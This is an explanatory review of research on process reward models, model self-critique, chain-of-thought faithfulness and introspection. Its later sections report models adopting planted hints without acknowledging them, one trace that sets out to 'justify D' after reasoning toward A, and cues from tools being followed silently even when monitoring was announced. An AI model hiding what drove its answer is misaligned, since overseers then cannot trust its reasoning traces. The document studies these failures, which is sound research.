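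PRMs had the most trouble with knowledge errors, such as a false claim about biology that nothing in the problem contradicts. The four best PRMs missed 67% of these on average, compared with 51% of logical errors. The four best general models missed only 29% of the knowledge errors. The general models did worst on calculation errors, missing 36%, but the team ran them without extended reasoning, which is when models are most likely to miscalculate.

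Turning on the reasoning mode raised GPT-5.5's average outside mathematics from 50.1 to 58.9 and Qwen3-32B's from 36.7 to 45.4, while Gemini's rose only from 63.8 to 64.4. Even with reasoning on, all three still scored well below their own results in mathematics.

### Laboratory protocols

Training for one specific field can do more. In *BioPRM*, Shao, Ling and colleagues (2026) trained a PRM to check biological protocols, the written instructions for laboratory procedures. Each step is an operation, such as aligning one set of DNA sequences with another. A step can be reasonable in itself but wrong for the experiment, or impossible because an earlier step didn't produce the material it needs.

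On 2,649 test protocols, BioPRM flagged 70% of the wrong steps, and 85% of its flags were right. Its F1 for wrong steps was 76.9, using PRMBench's definitions of precision and recall. The best general model, Qwen3.8-flash-next, scored 57.7, while GPT-6-luna scored 47.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 scored 43.5. VersaPRM, despite its range of subjects, scored 39.7. Plain accuracy would be a poor measure because a checker that called every step correct would be right 88.5% of the time.

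These scores measure agreement with constructed labels more than with biologists. A language model planted the errors and proposed the labels. For the protocols the team collected, two people with biological expertise reviewed each sample without seeing the proposed labels. The other protocols came from an existing dataset, and nobody reviewed them again by hand. BioPRM also had an advantage over the general models because it was trained on errors planted in the same way. The protocols have at most seven steps, and the team lists natural errors and longer procedures as future work.

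BioPRM also classifies the errors it finds. Its F1 was highest for inappropriate operations (84.6), followed by wrong materials (71.9) and wrong quantities or conditions (66.1). It was lowest (60.0) for steps that depend on something no earlier step has provided, and BioPRM correctly identified only 49% of those. GPRM has similar difficulty with missing conditions in mathematics, so both models detect errors in written statements more reliably than omissions.

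### Searches, answers and reasoning

In *PRO-Step*, Kim, Lee and Kim (2026) trained a PRM for questions that a model answers by searching Wikipedia several times. They trained it on 109,664 steps that QwQ-32B had labelled as good or bad, where a step can be a search, a piece of reasoning or the final answer. To check the labels, the researchers judged the steps of 50 solutions themselves, using the same criteria, and agreed with QwQ-32B 84% of the time.

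That figure is for the model that produced the training labels, and the team did not directly compare the finished PRM with people. It also covers very little reasoning. Of the labelled steps, 71% are searches, 28% are answers and 0.5% are only reasoning. If the 50 solutions were typical, they contained about 175 steps, perhaps one of which was only reasoning.

Kim and colleagues also report agreement by type of step, but these figures come from a separate audit in which Claude Opus 4.7 judged 500 steps. They measure agreement between two models, with no human involved:

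| Type of step | Steps audited | Agreement | Cohen's κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 200 | 91% | 0.82 |
| Search | 249 | 77% | 0.52 |
| Reasoning | 50 | 56% | 0.12 |

Cohen's κ corrects for agreement that would happen by chance. If the observed agreement is *p* and the agreement expected by chance is *q*,

κ = (p − q) / (1 − q),

so κ is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. A κ of 0.12 with 56% agreement means that chance alone would have produced about 50%. On reasoning steps, the two models hardly agreed more often than coin tosses would.

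Answer steps are easier to label partly because QwQ-32B was given the correct answer. For reasoning steps, it had to judge whether the step extracted useful information or identified a real gap in what the model knew. Kim and colleagues attribute the low agreement to the subjectivity of that judgement. They add that reasoning steps made up only a tenth of the audit and are even rarer in their training data, so the effect on their PRM is probably small. But in most other uses of step checking, nearly every step is a reasoning step.

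The ProcessBench annotators looked for errors, while QwQ-32B also had to reject steps that were correct but unhelpful. It is harder to agree on whether a step is useful than on whether it is correct, so judging both makes mathematical reasoning harder to label than it has to be. A PRM trained on labels that mix the two will reproduce some of that disagreement.

### Longer solutions

Most of this evidence comes from short solutions. ProcessBench solutions average between five and nine steps, and at most 10% of the solutions in any of its sets have 15 or more steps. Current reasoning models often write much longer traces.

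Even if a checker is equally accurate on every step, it is more likely to reject a sound solution when the solution is long. Suppose it wrongly flags 2% of sound steps, independently of one another, and rejects any solution with a flagged step. It would pass 87% of sound solutions with seven steps but only 13% of those with 100.

Longer solutions usually belong to harder problems, so the effects of length and difficulty are hard to separate. OlympiadBench solutions are slightly longer than Omni-MATH ones, yet five of the seven checkers compared above did better on OlympiadBench, so a small difference in length seems to matter less than difficulty. Among the fields in LSR-Ben, Gemini did worst on deductive logic and analogies, which have the longest solutions. But the subject clearly matters too, because the mathematical PRM had its highest score outside mathematics on analogies and its lowest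 on abductive problems, whose solutions are of average length.

Long traces also contain more detours, which can look like mistakes until later steps show why they were needed. When the GPRM checker could read the later steps, it placed the first error at the wrong step in 15.7% of cases, down from 37.6% without them, mainly because it stopped treating detours as errors. On ProcessBench, removing the later steps cut an early version's F1 from 72.3 to 56.3.

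Passing on the verdicts for earlier steps also helped, as F1 fell to 61.1 without them. However, one wrong verdict may influence the next, a problem that ThinkPRM also has. Reading ahead used only about 10% more tokens when the solution was already finished. To judge a step while a model is still writing, GPRM first needs the rest of the solution to be completed, which raised token use by 72% in a guided search.

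AI agents produce some of the longest records, and checkers still miss about half of the first errors in them. The best model Fan and colleagues trained with TIPS located 49.1% of first errors on average across four sets of agent tasks. On a different benchmark, GPRM located 54.0%, compared with 28.0% for GPT-4.1 when the researchers simply asked it to find the error. These percentages don't count sound records that were correctly passed, so they are not comparable with F1 scores.

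### When a score can replace an expert

For short solutions to school and competition mathematics, a good checker can reasonably replace one expert reader. The best checkers disagree with the expert consensus only slightly more often than the individual experts whose judgements formed it. However, the chance that a flagged step is actually wrong also depends on how common errors are.

ProcessBench contains almost two faulty solutions for every sound one, whereas a strong model may produce mostly sound work. If 50 of 1,000 solutions of Omni-MATH difficulty were faulty, a checker with the rates measured for o1-mini would locate 37 of the errors and raise 79 false alarms. The average annotator, by the estimate above, would locate about 41 errors and raise 56 false alarms. Neither should reject a solution without a second look, but reading a hundred or so flagged steps is far less work than reading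 1,000 solutions.

A passing score is less reliable when the likely error is a missing condition or a circular argument, or when the subject is outside mathematics. In those cases, an expert still needs to read the whole solution, because checking only the flagged steps would miss too many errors. The same applies to judging whether a step was useful. Researchers would have to show that people can agree on which steps are useful before a score could replace their judgement.

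## Can a model find the errors in its own steps?

Self-critique, in which a model judges its own steps, requires three abilities: detecting that something is wrong, locating the faulty step and repairing it. In the cosine solution, the model detects a problem if it works out that cos 568° is negative but cos 28° is positive. It locates the error by tracing the wrong sign back to the identity in step 2, and repairs it by finding an identity that holds and redoing the steps that follow. An experiment that measures only whether the final answer improves can't show which of the three abilities failed.

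### Early tests of self-review

Several early papers reported that models gave better answers after reviewing their own work. Huang, Chen and colleagues repeated some of these experiments in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023). The model answers a question, writes feedback on its answer, then answers again with the feedback in its prompt. It can review and revise its answer up to two times.

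In the original experiments, software compared each answer with the answer key and stopped the process as soon as one was correct. Huang and colleagues ran the procedure with and without this stopping rule.

| Model and test | First answer | Up to two reviews, stopping when the key says "right" | Two reviews, no key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, grade-school maths | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, common-sense questions | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
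| GPT-4, grade-school maths | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, common-sense questions | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

The stopping rule gives the model some information about the correct answer. Accuracy can't fall, because the model never revises a right answer and retries only the questions it got wrong. Even guessing would raise accuracy on the common-sense questions, which have five options. A solver that started at 75.8% and then guessed at random among the options it hadn't tried would reach 87.9% after two retries, close to the 89.7% that GPT-3.5 reached by reviewing its work.

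Without the answer key, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer to about three quarters of the maths problems. It changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse. On the common-sense questions, the wrong options often look relevant, and Huang and colleagues think that asking the model to review its answer pushed it to switch. The GPT-4 results are less certain because each test used 200 questions, and the drop in maths amounts to 13 questions.

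Some of the gains credited to self-correction had other causes. In one constrained writing task, the feedback prompt contained instructions that the first prompt had left out. When the first prompt had better instructions, the first attempt scored 81.8, and reviewing it lowered the score to 75.1. Gains from extra computation can also be mistaken for self-correction. When three copies of ChatGPT debated grade-school problems, they reached 83.0% with nine responses, but a simple vote over nine separate answers reached 88.2%.

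### Locating an error and repairing it

In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) tested finding errors and correcting them separately. Their dataset, BIG-Bench Mistake, has 2,186 reasoning traces that Google's PaLM 2 wrote for five simple tasks, such as sorting words alphabetically and closing brackets in the right order. The annotators agreed almost perfectly on where the first errors were.

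GPT-4 was the best of the five models tested at locating the first error. It was right on 40% of the traces when it named the step immediately and on 53% when it judged the steps one at a time. It was also weak at detecting whether a trace contained an error at all. On word sorting, the researchers counted any reported mistake as a prediction that the answer was wrong, and GPT-4 scored between 81 and 85, compared with 78 for calling every answer wrong.

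To test whether PaLM 2 could repair its errors, the team told it where the first error in its trace was. The model had up to eight tries to replace that step with a different one, and then finished the solution. For comparison, the team also had it restart from randomly chosen steps.

| Task | Wrong answers fixed, true location | Wrong answers fixed, random location | Right answers lost, true location |
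|---|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | 23.5% | 11.8% | 11.1% |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 43.9% | 20.4% | 6.7% |
| Logical deduction | 36.9% | 21.6% | 11.4% |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 18.0% | 10.6% | 0% |
| Closing brackets | 18.1% | 5.2% | 6.8% |

Knowing the error's location increased the number of repairs by a factor of about two or more. Most of the wrong answers still stayed wrong, so "can correct them" is generous. The true location is also an outside hint, much like the answer key. On its own, PaLM 2 could locate the first error in only about a quarter of the traces.

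The right answers in the last column came from solutions with a wrong step, so the model lost answers it had reached by luck. Losses like these matter more for a strong solver, which has few wrong answers to fix. Tyen and colleagues calculate that, at the rates for tracking objects, repair would raise a solver with 50% accuracy to 68.6% but lower one with 99% accuracy to 92.8%.

Models have since become much better at locating errors of this kind. von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, ran the same benchmark on newer models. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from 2025, averaged 84% across the five tasks, compared with 40% for GPT-4. That comparison somewhat overstates o3's advantage because it uses GPT-4's immediate answers. On the object-tracking task, GPT-4 had already scored 91% in 2023 when it reasoned about each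 step, and o3 scored 92%.

PaLM 2 wrote all of these traces, so the new scores don't show how well a model finds its own errors. A second experiment comes closer to testing this. The team took correct traces from nine open reasoning models, inserted a wrong step or a false fact, and let each model continue its own trace. The models usually still reached the right answer, although recovering could more than triple the length of the trace. Phrases such as "wait" and "let me check" seem to help the models recover. When another model paraphrased the traces, it tended to remove these phrases, and accuracy fell.

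This recovery is limited evidence of self-critique because the models had already solved all of the problems and a different model wrote the errors. A model is more likely to notice a false fact if it would never have written that fact itself.

### Solving the step again

*SelfCheck* is an early method that avoids asking the model whether a step is right. Miao, Teh and Rainforth (2023), in *SelfCheck*, argue that models get much more practice at solving problems than at checking solutions, and that a direct check is likely to repeat the original mistake. Their method has four stages, each in a separate call to the model. For step 2 of the cosine solution, they could go like this:

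1. *Target.* The model describes the purpose of the step in one sentence: to find an angle between 0° and 180° with the same cosine as 208°.
2. *Information.* It picks out what the step depends on, which here is the result of step 1 and the range given in the question.
3. *Regeneration.* It carries out the target from that information alone, without seeing the original step. If it uses the correct symmetry, it gets 152°.
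4. *Comparison.* It decides whether the new result supports the original step, contradicts it or isn't directly related to it. Here cos 152° contradicts cos(−28°).

The score for the whole solution is

w = 2σ(−C − 0.3U),

where C is the number of contradicted steps, U is the number of steps with an unrelated result, and σ is the sigmoid function. A solution with no failed checks scores 1, and a single contradiction lowers the score to 0.54. The method then uses the scores as weights in a vote over several solutions.

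On 100 multiple-choice maths problems, SelfCheck judged GPT-3.5's solutions correctly 66.7% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Asking GPT-3.5 to check the whole solution gave 55.0%, because it labelled nearly every solution correct. Asking it to look for errors in each step, given only the relevant information, raised this to 63.1%. Most of the improvement therefore came from narrowing the task, and SelfCheck added the other 3.6 points by regenerating each step.

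The gains in final answers were modest. GPT-3.5 wrote two solutions to each grade-school problem, and exactly one was right for 23% of the problems. In those cases, SelfCheck's weights led to the right solution about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for choosing at random.

### A critique after every step

SelfCheck uses a model as it comes. Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Stepwise Think-Critique*, train a model to judge its work as it goes. After each step, the model writes a short justification and a verdict, 1 for correct or 0 for incorrect, before it moves on. The base is a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters. It first imitates about 5,000 solutions to which GPT-5 had added critiques, and then learns by reinforcement with three rewards:

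- The *answer reward* is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 otherwise.
- The *critique-consistency reward* is 1 if the model's verdict on its last step matches whether the answer is right. It affects only the critiques, not the reasoning.
- The *format reward* is the share of steps that have a properly formed critique. It has a weight of only 0.05.

The consistency reward ignores every verdict except the last. Suppose the model writes the cosine solution and its wrong answer, 28, with one of three sets of verdicts:

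| Verdicts on steps 0 to 4 | What the critique does | Answer reward | Consistency reward | Format reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 | Locates the false identity and rejects the answer | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 | Misses the identity but rejects the answer | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 0, 1, 1 | Locates the identity but accepts the answer | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The first two earn the same total, although only one of them finds the error. The third also finds the error but earns less. Xu and colleagues expect that rewarding the last verdict will also improve the earlier ones, as does TIPS.

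To test this, they had GPT-5-mini label the steps of 1,200 solutions. The last column of the table pools the published counts for all five maths tests, and the other two columns are averages over the tests.

| Training | Correct steps accepted | Wrong steps caught | Flagged steps that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 94.3% | 31.1% | 59% |
| Reinforcement without the consistency reward | 93.9% | 31.6% | 57% |
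| Reinforcement with the consistency reward | 85.1% | 57.3% | 49% |

Rewarding the last verdict changed the earlier verdicts. The model caught far more wrong steps, partly because it flagged about twice as many steps as before. Half of its flags were false alarms.

The false alarms may be more common than that, because GPT-5-mini labelled the steps, not a person, and it seems to be strict. On the AIME solutions, it called 19.2% of the steps wrong, while Claude Opus 4.7 called only 10.1% wrong. Xu and colleagues point out that the balance between accepting correct steps and catching wrong ones hardly depends on which labels they use. But the share of flags that were right was 48% with GPT-5-mini's labels and works out at about 27% with Claude's.

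The critiques also didn't help the model solve problems. It answered 48.4% correctly when it wrote critiques and 48.5% when a different prompt told it to leave them out. In this experiment, the model noticed more errors but didn't repair more of them. The result comes from one training run of one small model, so a larger model might make better use of its critiques.

### Rewarding an honest account of a proof

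A proof has no final answer to compare with a key, so a model that writes proofs needs another source of feedback. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese company DeepSeek had mathematicians score model-written proofs as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound overall, with minor errors or gaps) or 0 (fatally flawed). They used these scores to train a verifier to list a proof's problems and predict its score.

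A verifier can predict the right score while listing problems that don't exist. The team therefore trained a second checker, a *meta-verifier*, to judge whether the listed problems are real and justify the score. Adding this judgement to the verifier's reward raised the meta-verifier's average quality rating of the analyses from 0.85 to 0.96 without making the verifier's scores less accurate.

The model that wrote the proofs tended to call them correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. It could, however, fix problems that the verifier pointed out.

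To change this, the team had the model follow each proof with an analysis and a score of its own. Let *s* be the verifier's score for the proof, *s′* the model's own score, and *m* the meta-verifier's score for the analysis. If the format is right, the reward is

R = 0.76s + 0.24 × (1 − |s′ − s|) × m.

A model that submits a fatally flawed proof gets a reward of 0 if it claims the proof is correct and 0.24 if it accurately describes the flaws. A correct proof with an accurate analysis gets 1. An accurate analysis therefore always earns some reward, but the model earns much more by finding and fixing the flaws before it answers. Unlike the consistency reward in Stepwise Think-Critique, this formula also rewards the model for identifying the right problems.

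The trained model could use its own verdicts to improve its work. On problems from the shortlist for the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, average proof quality rose as the model got more chances to revise, up to eight attempts in all. The proofs it rated highest were better than average. DeepSeek's own verifier graded the proofs, so the test doesn't rule out errors that both the model and the verifier miss.

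Human experts graded a harder test, in which one model wrote and checked all the proofs. The model began with 64 proofs per problem and 64 analyses of each proof, then revised the best proofs for up to 16 rounds. It solved five of the six problems from the 2025 Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition on which the best human score was 90. Shao and colleagues add that when the model failed to solve a problem, it could usually identify the real flaws in its proof. This is good evidence that a model can learn to find its own errors, given expert labels to start from and a lot of computation.

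Smaller models can learn some of this too. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that models trained to verify their own solutions judged them much more accurately. They also recovered from corrupted reasoning more often than models trained only to solve problems.

### Are models easier on their own errors?

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed the same error in two positions. In one version, the user's message contains the mistake, for example that 1 + 1 is 3. In the other, the mistake is in the model's own reply, and the model continues from there. The *blind spot* is

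1 − (accuracy after its own error) / (accuracy after the user's error).

On average, 14 open models without reasoning training recovered from errors in their own replies only about a third as often as from errors elsewhere, a blind spot of 64.5%.

Most of this blind spot seems to come from a failure to start checking, rather than from favouritism towards the model's own text. A user's false statement invites a response, but nothing prompts the model to re-examine its own reply. Adding the word "Wait" after the error cut the blind spot by 89.3%, even though the error was still in the model's own text. Tsui also found that ordinary training data contains hardly any examples of a writer correcting a mistake midway. Training one small model on 5,306 examples with such corrections cut its blind spot by 76%. Reasoning models, which learn from many such examples, had a small blind spot or none.

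The models in that experiment had not made the errors themselves. Tsui also collected errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as the user's. The models then caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them, so changing the apparent author helped only a little.

In other experiments, researchers tell the model who wrote the text. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) found that models rated their own earlier outputs more favourably than identical outputs attributed to another model. The tasks included judging code and harm, and this bias matters when a model monitors its own behaviour for safety. But *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) found that when a model judged only whether its answer was correct, it behaved much the same straight after writing the answer as it did when judging as a separate reader. Showing the judge the reasoning had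 a much larger effect, because a plausible chain of steps could make a wrong answer look right.

The kind of task may explain the difference. According to *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026), the bias is clearest when models score the quality of free-form text. In that study, four models showed little or no reluctance to accept fixes to their own drafts that a program had confirmed to be correct. Some apparent bias is also accurate judgment. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) cites work showing that, on questions with checkable answers, strong models often prefer their own answers because those answers are right.

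Hiding the author doesn't remove the problem. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models judged answers to questions about medical images without being told which model had written them. On average, they still favoured their own answers, and more strongly when those answers were wrong. General favouritism can't fully explain why the bias was stronger for wrong answers. More likely, whatever led a model to a wrong answer also made that answer look right when the model checked it.

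How easy the errors are to find also matters. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro was worse at rejecting its own faulty work than that of GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4. But all three models, including Claude itself, found errors most easily in the solutions of Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three. A weak model may therefore find its own errors more easily than a stronger model's, because its own are more obvious.

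### Shared blind spots and easier checks

The main objection to self-critique is that a model has the same gaps when it checks a solution as when it wrote it. This matters more for errors the model makes consistently than for occasional slips. Suppose the model solves step 2 again, as in SelfCheck. If it uses the false identity in one of every ten attempts, a new attempt will avoid it nine times out of ten and could expose the mistake. If it uses the identity in nine of every ten attempts, most new attempts will repeat the mistake and so confirm it.

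Checks by other models support the objection. In SelfCheck's tests, the weaker GPT-3.5 was slightly more useful than GPT-4 for checking GPT-4's solutions on the two easier sets of problems, but GPT-4 was the better checker on competition problems. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) tested many more pairs and found that models accept wrong solutions more often when the solver is the same model or one from the same family, and that the rate rises with the similarity between solver and checker.

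The usual reply is that checking can be easier than solving. To solve the cosine problem, a model has to find an identity that works, but it can reject step 2 without knowing the correct identity. It only has to find one angle, such as 30°, for which the identity in that step fails. This works even if the model would use the false identity again, as long as it tests the identity instead of repeating the derivation.

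*SVSR* (2026) compared the two approaches on problems that combine text and images. Solving the problem again was more accurate overall, but it was strongly biased towards confirming the answer. That bias is hard to see from accuracy alone when most answers are right. Trying to derive a contradiction from the answer gave more balanced verdicts.

A check can also use evidence that the steps don't contain. In *AudioRSI* (Fan, Ren and colleagues, 2026), a model compared its own attempts to answer questions about sound recordings. It had access to the recording while judging, so it could reject an argument that cited a sound that wasn't in it. Calculators and computer programs can provide such evidence in mathematics.

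Checking a solution isn't always easier than producing one, though. A long proof may have no quick test, so the checker has to follow every line. DeepSeek's researchers say that models trained only on final answers often accept invalid proofs with obvious flaws, which is why they trained verification separately.

Such training may work partly because models already hold information about their errors that they don't use. *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (2026) discusses an experiment in which researchers trained a classifier on a model's internal activity to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. On one set of questions, the classifier scored 0.85 on a scale where 1 is perfect, while the model's responses when asked whether its answers were true scored 0.74. At least some errors that a model misses when asked can therefore be detected from its internal activity.

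Current reasoning models often gain little from reviewing their own finished solutions because they already check their work as they solve. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* found that the stronger model families it tested checked their work while solving in 73% to 96% of cases. These families gained least from verifying their own solutions and most from a checker of a different family. The model's own checks have already missed any error left in a finished solution, so another review by the same model is most useful when it tests the step in a new way.

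## Does a coherent trace show how the model reached its answer?

A coherent trace doesn't necessarily show how the model reached its answer. Step checkers evaluate only what the model wrote, and a model can write sound steps that had little to do with its choice of answer. If the prompt for the cosine problem had included the correct answer, 152, the model could copy it and then write a correct derivation from 568° to 208° to 152°. A PRM would rightly give every step a high score, but the trace wouldn't show that the model had copied the answer.

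In *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, Dhoot and Hao (2026) planted wrong answers in prompts. In one trace, Claude Opus 4.8 worked out that the answer to a biology question "should be A" and then wrote, "Let me reconsider the biology to justify D." This trace is faithful in one respect, because the model wrote down what it was doing. Without that sentence, a reader would have seen only an argument for D.

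### Testing faithfulness with hints

Researchers usually can't look up what caused an answer, so they plant a cause themselves and see whether the trace mentions it. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested 12 open reasoning models on 498 multiple-choice questions in four stages:

1. The model answers the question without a hint.
2. It answers again with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a note that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
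3. If the model switches to the hinted option, Young counts the hint as having influenced it.
4. For those answers only, Claude Sonnet 4 reads the trace and judges whether the reasoning openly relies on the hint.

The faithfulness rate is the share of influenced answers whose traces pass the last stage. Hints that added text to the prompt changed the answer about a third of the time (10,276 cases). The traces acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases, from 39.7% for the least faithful model to 89.9% for the most faithful. Larger models were not clearly more faithful than smaller ones.

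| What the hint cited | Influenced answers | Acknowledged, according to Claude | Acknowledged, second method |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own earlier answer | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| An expert's opinion | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The answer an automatic grader expects | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| An answer key obtained without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

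The second method accepted any trace that contained a telltale phrase, such as "the professor believes", and sent only the rest to a panel of models. The two methods differ by 43 points on expert opinions, probably because many traces mention the professor but then give other reasons for choosing the same option.

A faithfulness rate therefore depends heavily on what counts as an acknowledgement, and also on how the hint is worded. Chen and colleagues, who designed this set of hints in 2025, reported 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Young measured 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1 and thinks more explicit hints and a more lenient judge explain much of the difference.

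People who see only the final reply learn much less than those who also see the trace. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), models acknowledged the hint in the trace but not in the reply for 55.4% of the answers it influenced, and in neither for 11.8%. The reply mentioned the hint in only about a third of cases.

Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that a trace can be incomplete without being unfaithful. A network computes in many parts at once, and a trace has to compress this into a sequence of sentences, so it will leave out some influences. In some of the models they tested, more than half of the traces that failed the hint test passed other tests of faithfulness. This is a fair objection to calling such traces dishonest, but it doesn't help someone who relies on the trace to find out what influenced the answer.

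How a hint works also affects whether a step checker can notice its influence. *Thought Branches* (2025) describes several possibilities. A hint might lead the model to write an obviously bad argument, which a step checker could catch. It might instead bias many sentences slightly, so each step could look reasonable. Researchers can tell the possibilities apart by restarting the model from different sentences and comparing the answers.

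### Newer models and harder hints

AI agents also pick up cues from emails, notes and other material they retrieve with tools. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open models cues about a user's leanings and then asked about contested matters, such as a county board's vote on resettling refugees. The cue was in either the user's message or a tool's output. It either stated the preference directly or implied it through something like an email chain.

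The team wanted to know how often the model followed the cue without stating a decision to do so. If *F* is the share of answers that take the cued side and *V* is the share of those whose traces state the decision, the rate is

F × (1 − V).

For example, if half of the answers take the cued side and 40% of their traces include the reason, the rate is 30%. In every model, *V* was 8 to 77 percentage points lower for cues from tools than for cues in the user's message. It was also lower when the model had to infer the preference. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close the gap between tools and messages.

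The rates may overstate concealment. Each question had two sides, and between 43% and 58% of the answers overall took the cued side, so some may have matched the cue by coincidence. In those cases, an accurate trace would not need to mention the cue.

Dhoot and Hao found that traces are more informative when a model has to do some work to use the hint. They tested 11 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on questions that each model could usually answer. The simple hint stated a wrong answer outright. The complex hint gave a rule, such as "the correct answer is the letter (X + D) mod 4", where A is 0, B is 1, C is 2 and D is 3. If X is 23 and the D in the formula is 3, the sum is 26, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 4, so the hinted answer is C.

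With simple hints, every model chose the planted answer without acknowledging the hint more often than it chose that answer with no hint. The difference ranged from 3 percentage points for two open models to 38 for GPT-5.5. Some of GPT-5.5's difference may arise because OpenAI provides a summary instead of the raw trace. With complex hints, the difference was at most 5 points, and models that used the hint usually wrote out the calculation.

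This supports a distinction between *rationalisation*, where the trace justifies an answer the model already has, and *computation*, where the model needs the written steps to get the answer. But the experiment can't show whether the models were unable to use the complex hints without writing out the steps or just disinclined to follow them. In a further test, some models could work out certain complex hints without writing anything, but they still usually showed the calculation. Dhoot and Hao suspect that this habit comes from training and that later training could remove it.

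Hard mathematics is therefore a relatively good case for step checking, because the model often needs its written steps. Even there, some steps may not matter, since Belkhiter and colleagues found that models often had the right answer well before the trace ended.

### Two senses of "introspective"

Researchers sometimes call a model introspective when it comments on its own reasoning, but the word has two senses. In the weak sense, the model rereads its own words and draws conclusions from them, which another model could also do with the same text. In the strong sense, the model reports on its internal state using information that isn't in the text.

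Philosophers call this kind of information *privileged access*. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, since you can know that you are hungry without watching your own behaviour. A language model can correctly guess its *sampling temperature*, the setting that controls how random its choice of words is, apparently without privileged access. Models seem to infer the temperature from how the text reads, which is introspection only in the weak sense. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), they guess their own temperature no better than another model's.

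Self-critique needs introspection only in the weak sense. A model can find the false identity in the cosine solution by reading step 2, as any other checker would. The model would need introspection in the strong sense to report that it had copied the answer and written the steps afterwards, when nothing in the text shows it.

### Probes for correctness

One requirement for the strong sense is that a model's internal state contains something worth reporting. Researchers test this with a *probe*, a small classifier trained on the model's activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes text. *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025) trained probes to predict whether the next intermediate answer in a trace would be correct. A small reasoning model's activations carried information about the answer's correctness before the model had written it.

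Some of that information may be about the question, because a probe can do well just by recognising hard problems. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) controlled for difficulty, solution length and the model's confidence in its words. With these controls, activations from early in the reasoning added little when the probe compared answers to different questions. But they still helped it tell a right answer from a wrong one to the same question, where difficulty can't explain the difference.

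A successful probe shows that the information exists, but the researcher reads it, not the model. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) notes that models asked for a confidence score often give high scores to wrong answers.

### Planting a concept

A more direct test is to change the model's internal state and ask the model whether it notices. Lindsey (2026) did this with Anthropic's Claude models in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. Lindsey recorded a model's activations when the prompt asked about a word such as "dust", then subtracted the average activations for other words to get a pattern for that word. Lindsey then told the model that researchers might inject a thought, added the pattern to its activations in some trials, and asked whether it detected anything.

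A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injected thought before naming the concept, and then named it correctly. This excludes cases where the model starts talking about the concept, such as dust, and infers the injection from its own words. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time with the best settings. The standard Claude models had no false positives in 100 trials without an injection, so their true false positive rate is probably below 3%. Injections also didn't make Opus 4.1 more likely to say yes to unrelated questions.

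Other researchers repeated the experiment on open models. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, used 821 concepts and two very large models. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) used a smaller model, Gemma3-27B, and suppressed the internal pattern that leads the model to refuse requests. The table gives the highest rates from any layer for the first two models.

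| Model | Reported an injection | Also named the concept | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 53.9% | 13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 31.7% | 12.9% | 0 of 50 |
| Gemma3-27B | 10.8% | 4.6% | 0% |
| Gemma3-27B, refusal suppressed | 63.8% | 24.1% | 7.3% |

The Gemma result suggests that models learn in training to deny having internal states, so a denial is weak evidence that a model detected nothing. But Qwen had only 30 control trials, so its actual false-alarm rate could be almost 10%.

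The models are much better at reporting that a concept was injected than at identifying it. When Qwen named the wrong concept, its answer was "apple" 75% of the time, whichever concept the researchers had injected. Some of its reports may also come from a tendency to answer yes to strange questions. At one of the settings that worked best, it claimed to feel as though it had hands in 29% of trials, although it reported injections more often.

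Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, tested whether models detect concepts injected into their activations or just notice anything unusual. In some trials, they left the activations unchanged and wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with a concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B often reported these trials as injected thoughts. When the researchers added "a manipulated prompt" as a possible answer, Llama performed at about chance, and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. A general sense that something is odd could explain both results.

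Performance also depends on the kind of state. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), an injected pain state changed a model's behaviour, and a probe could still detect it where the model formed its answer. The model could learn to name the state without error, but without that training it reported pain no more often than in matched control trials, except in one case where the rate was 2.2 percentage points higher.

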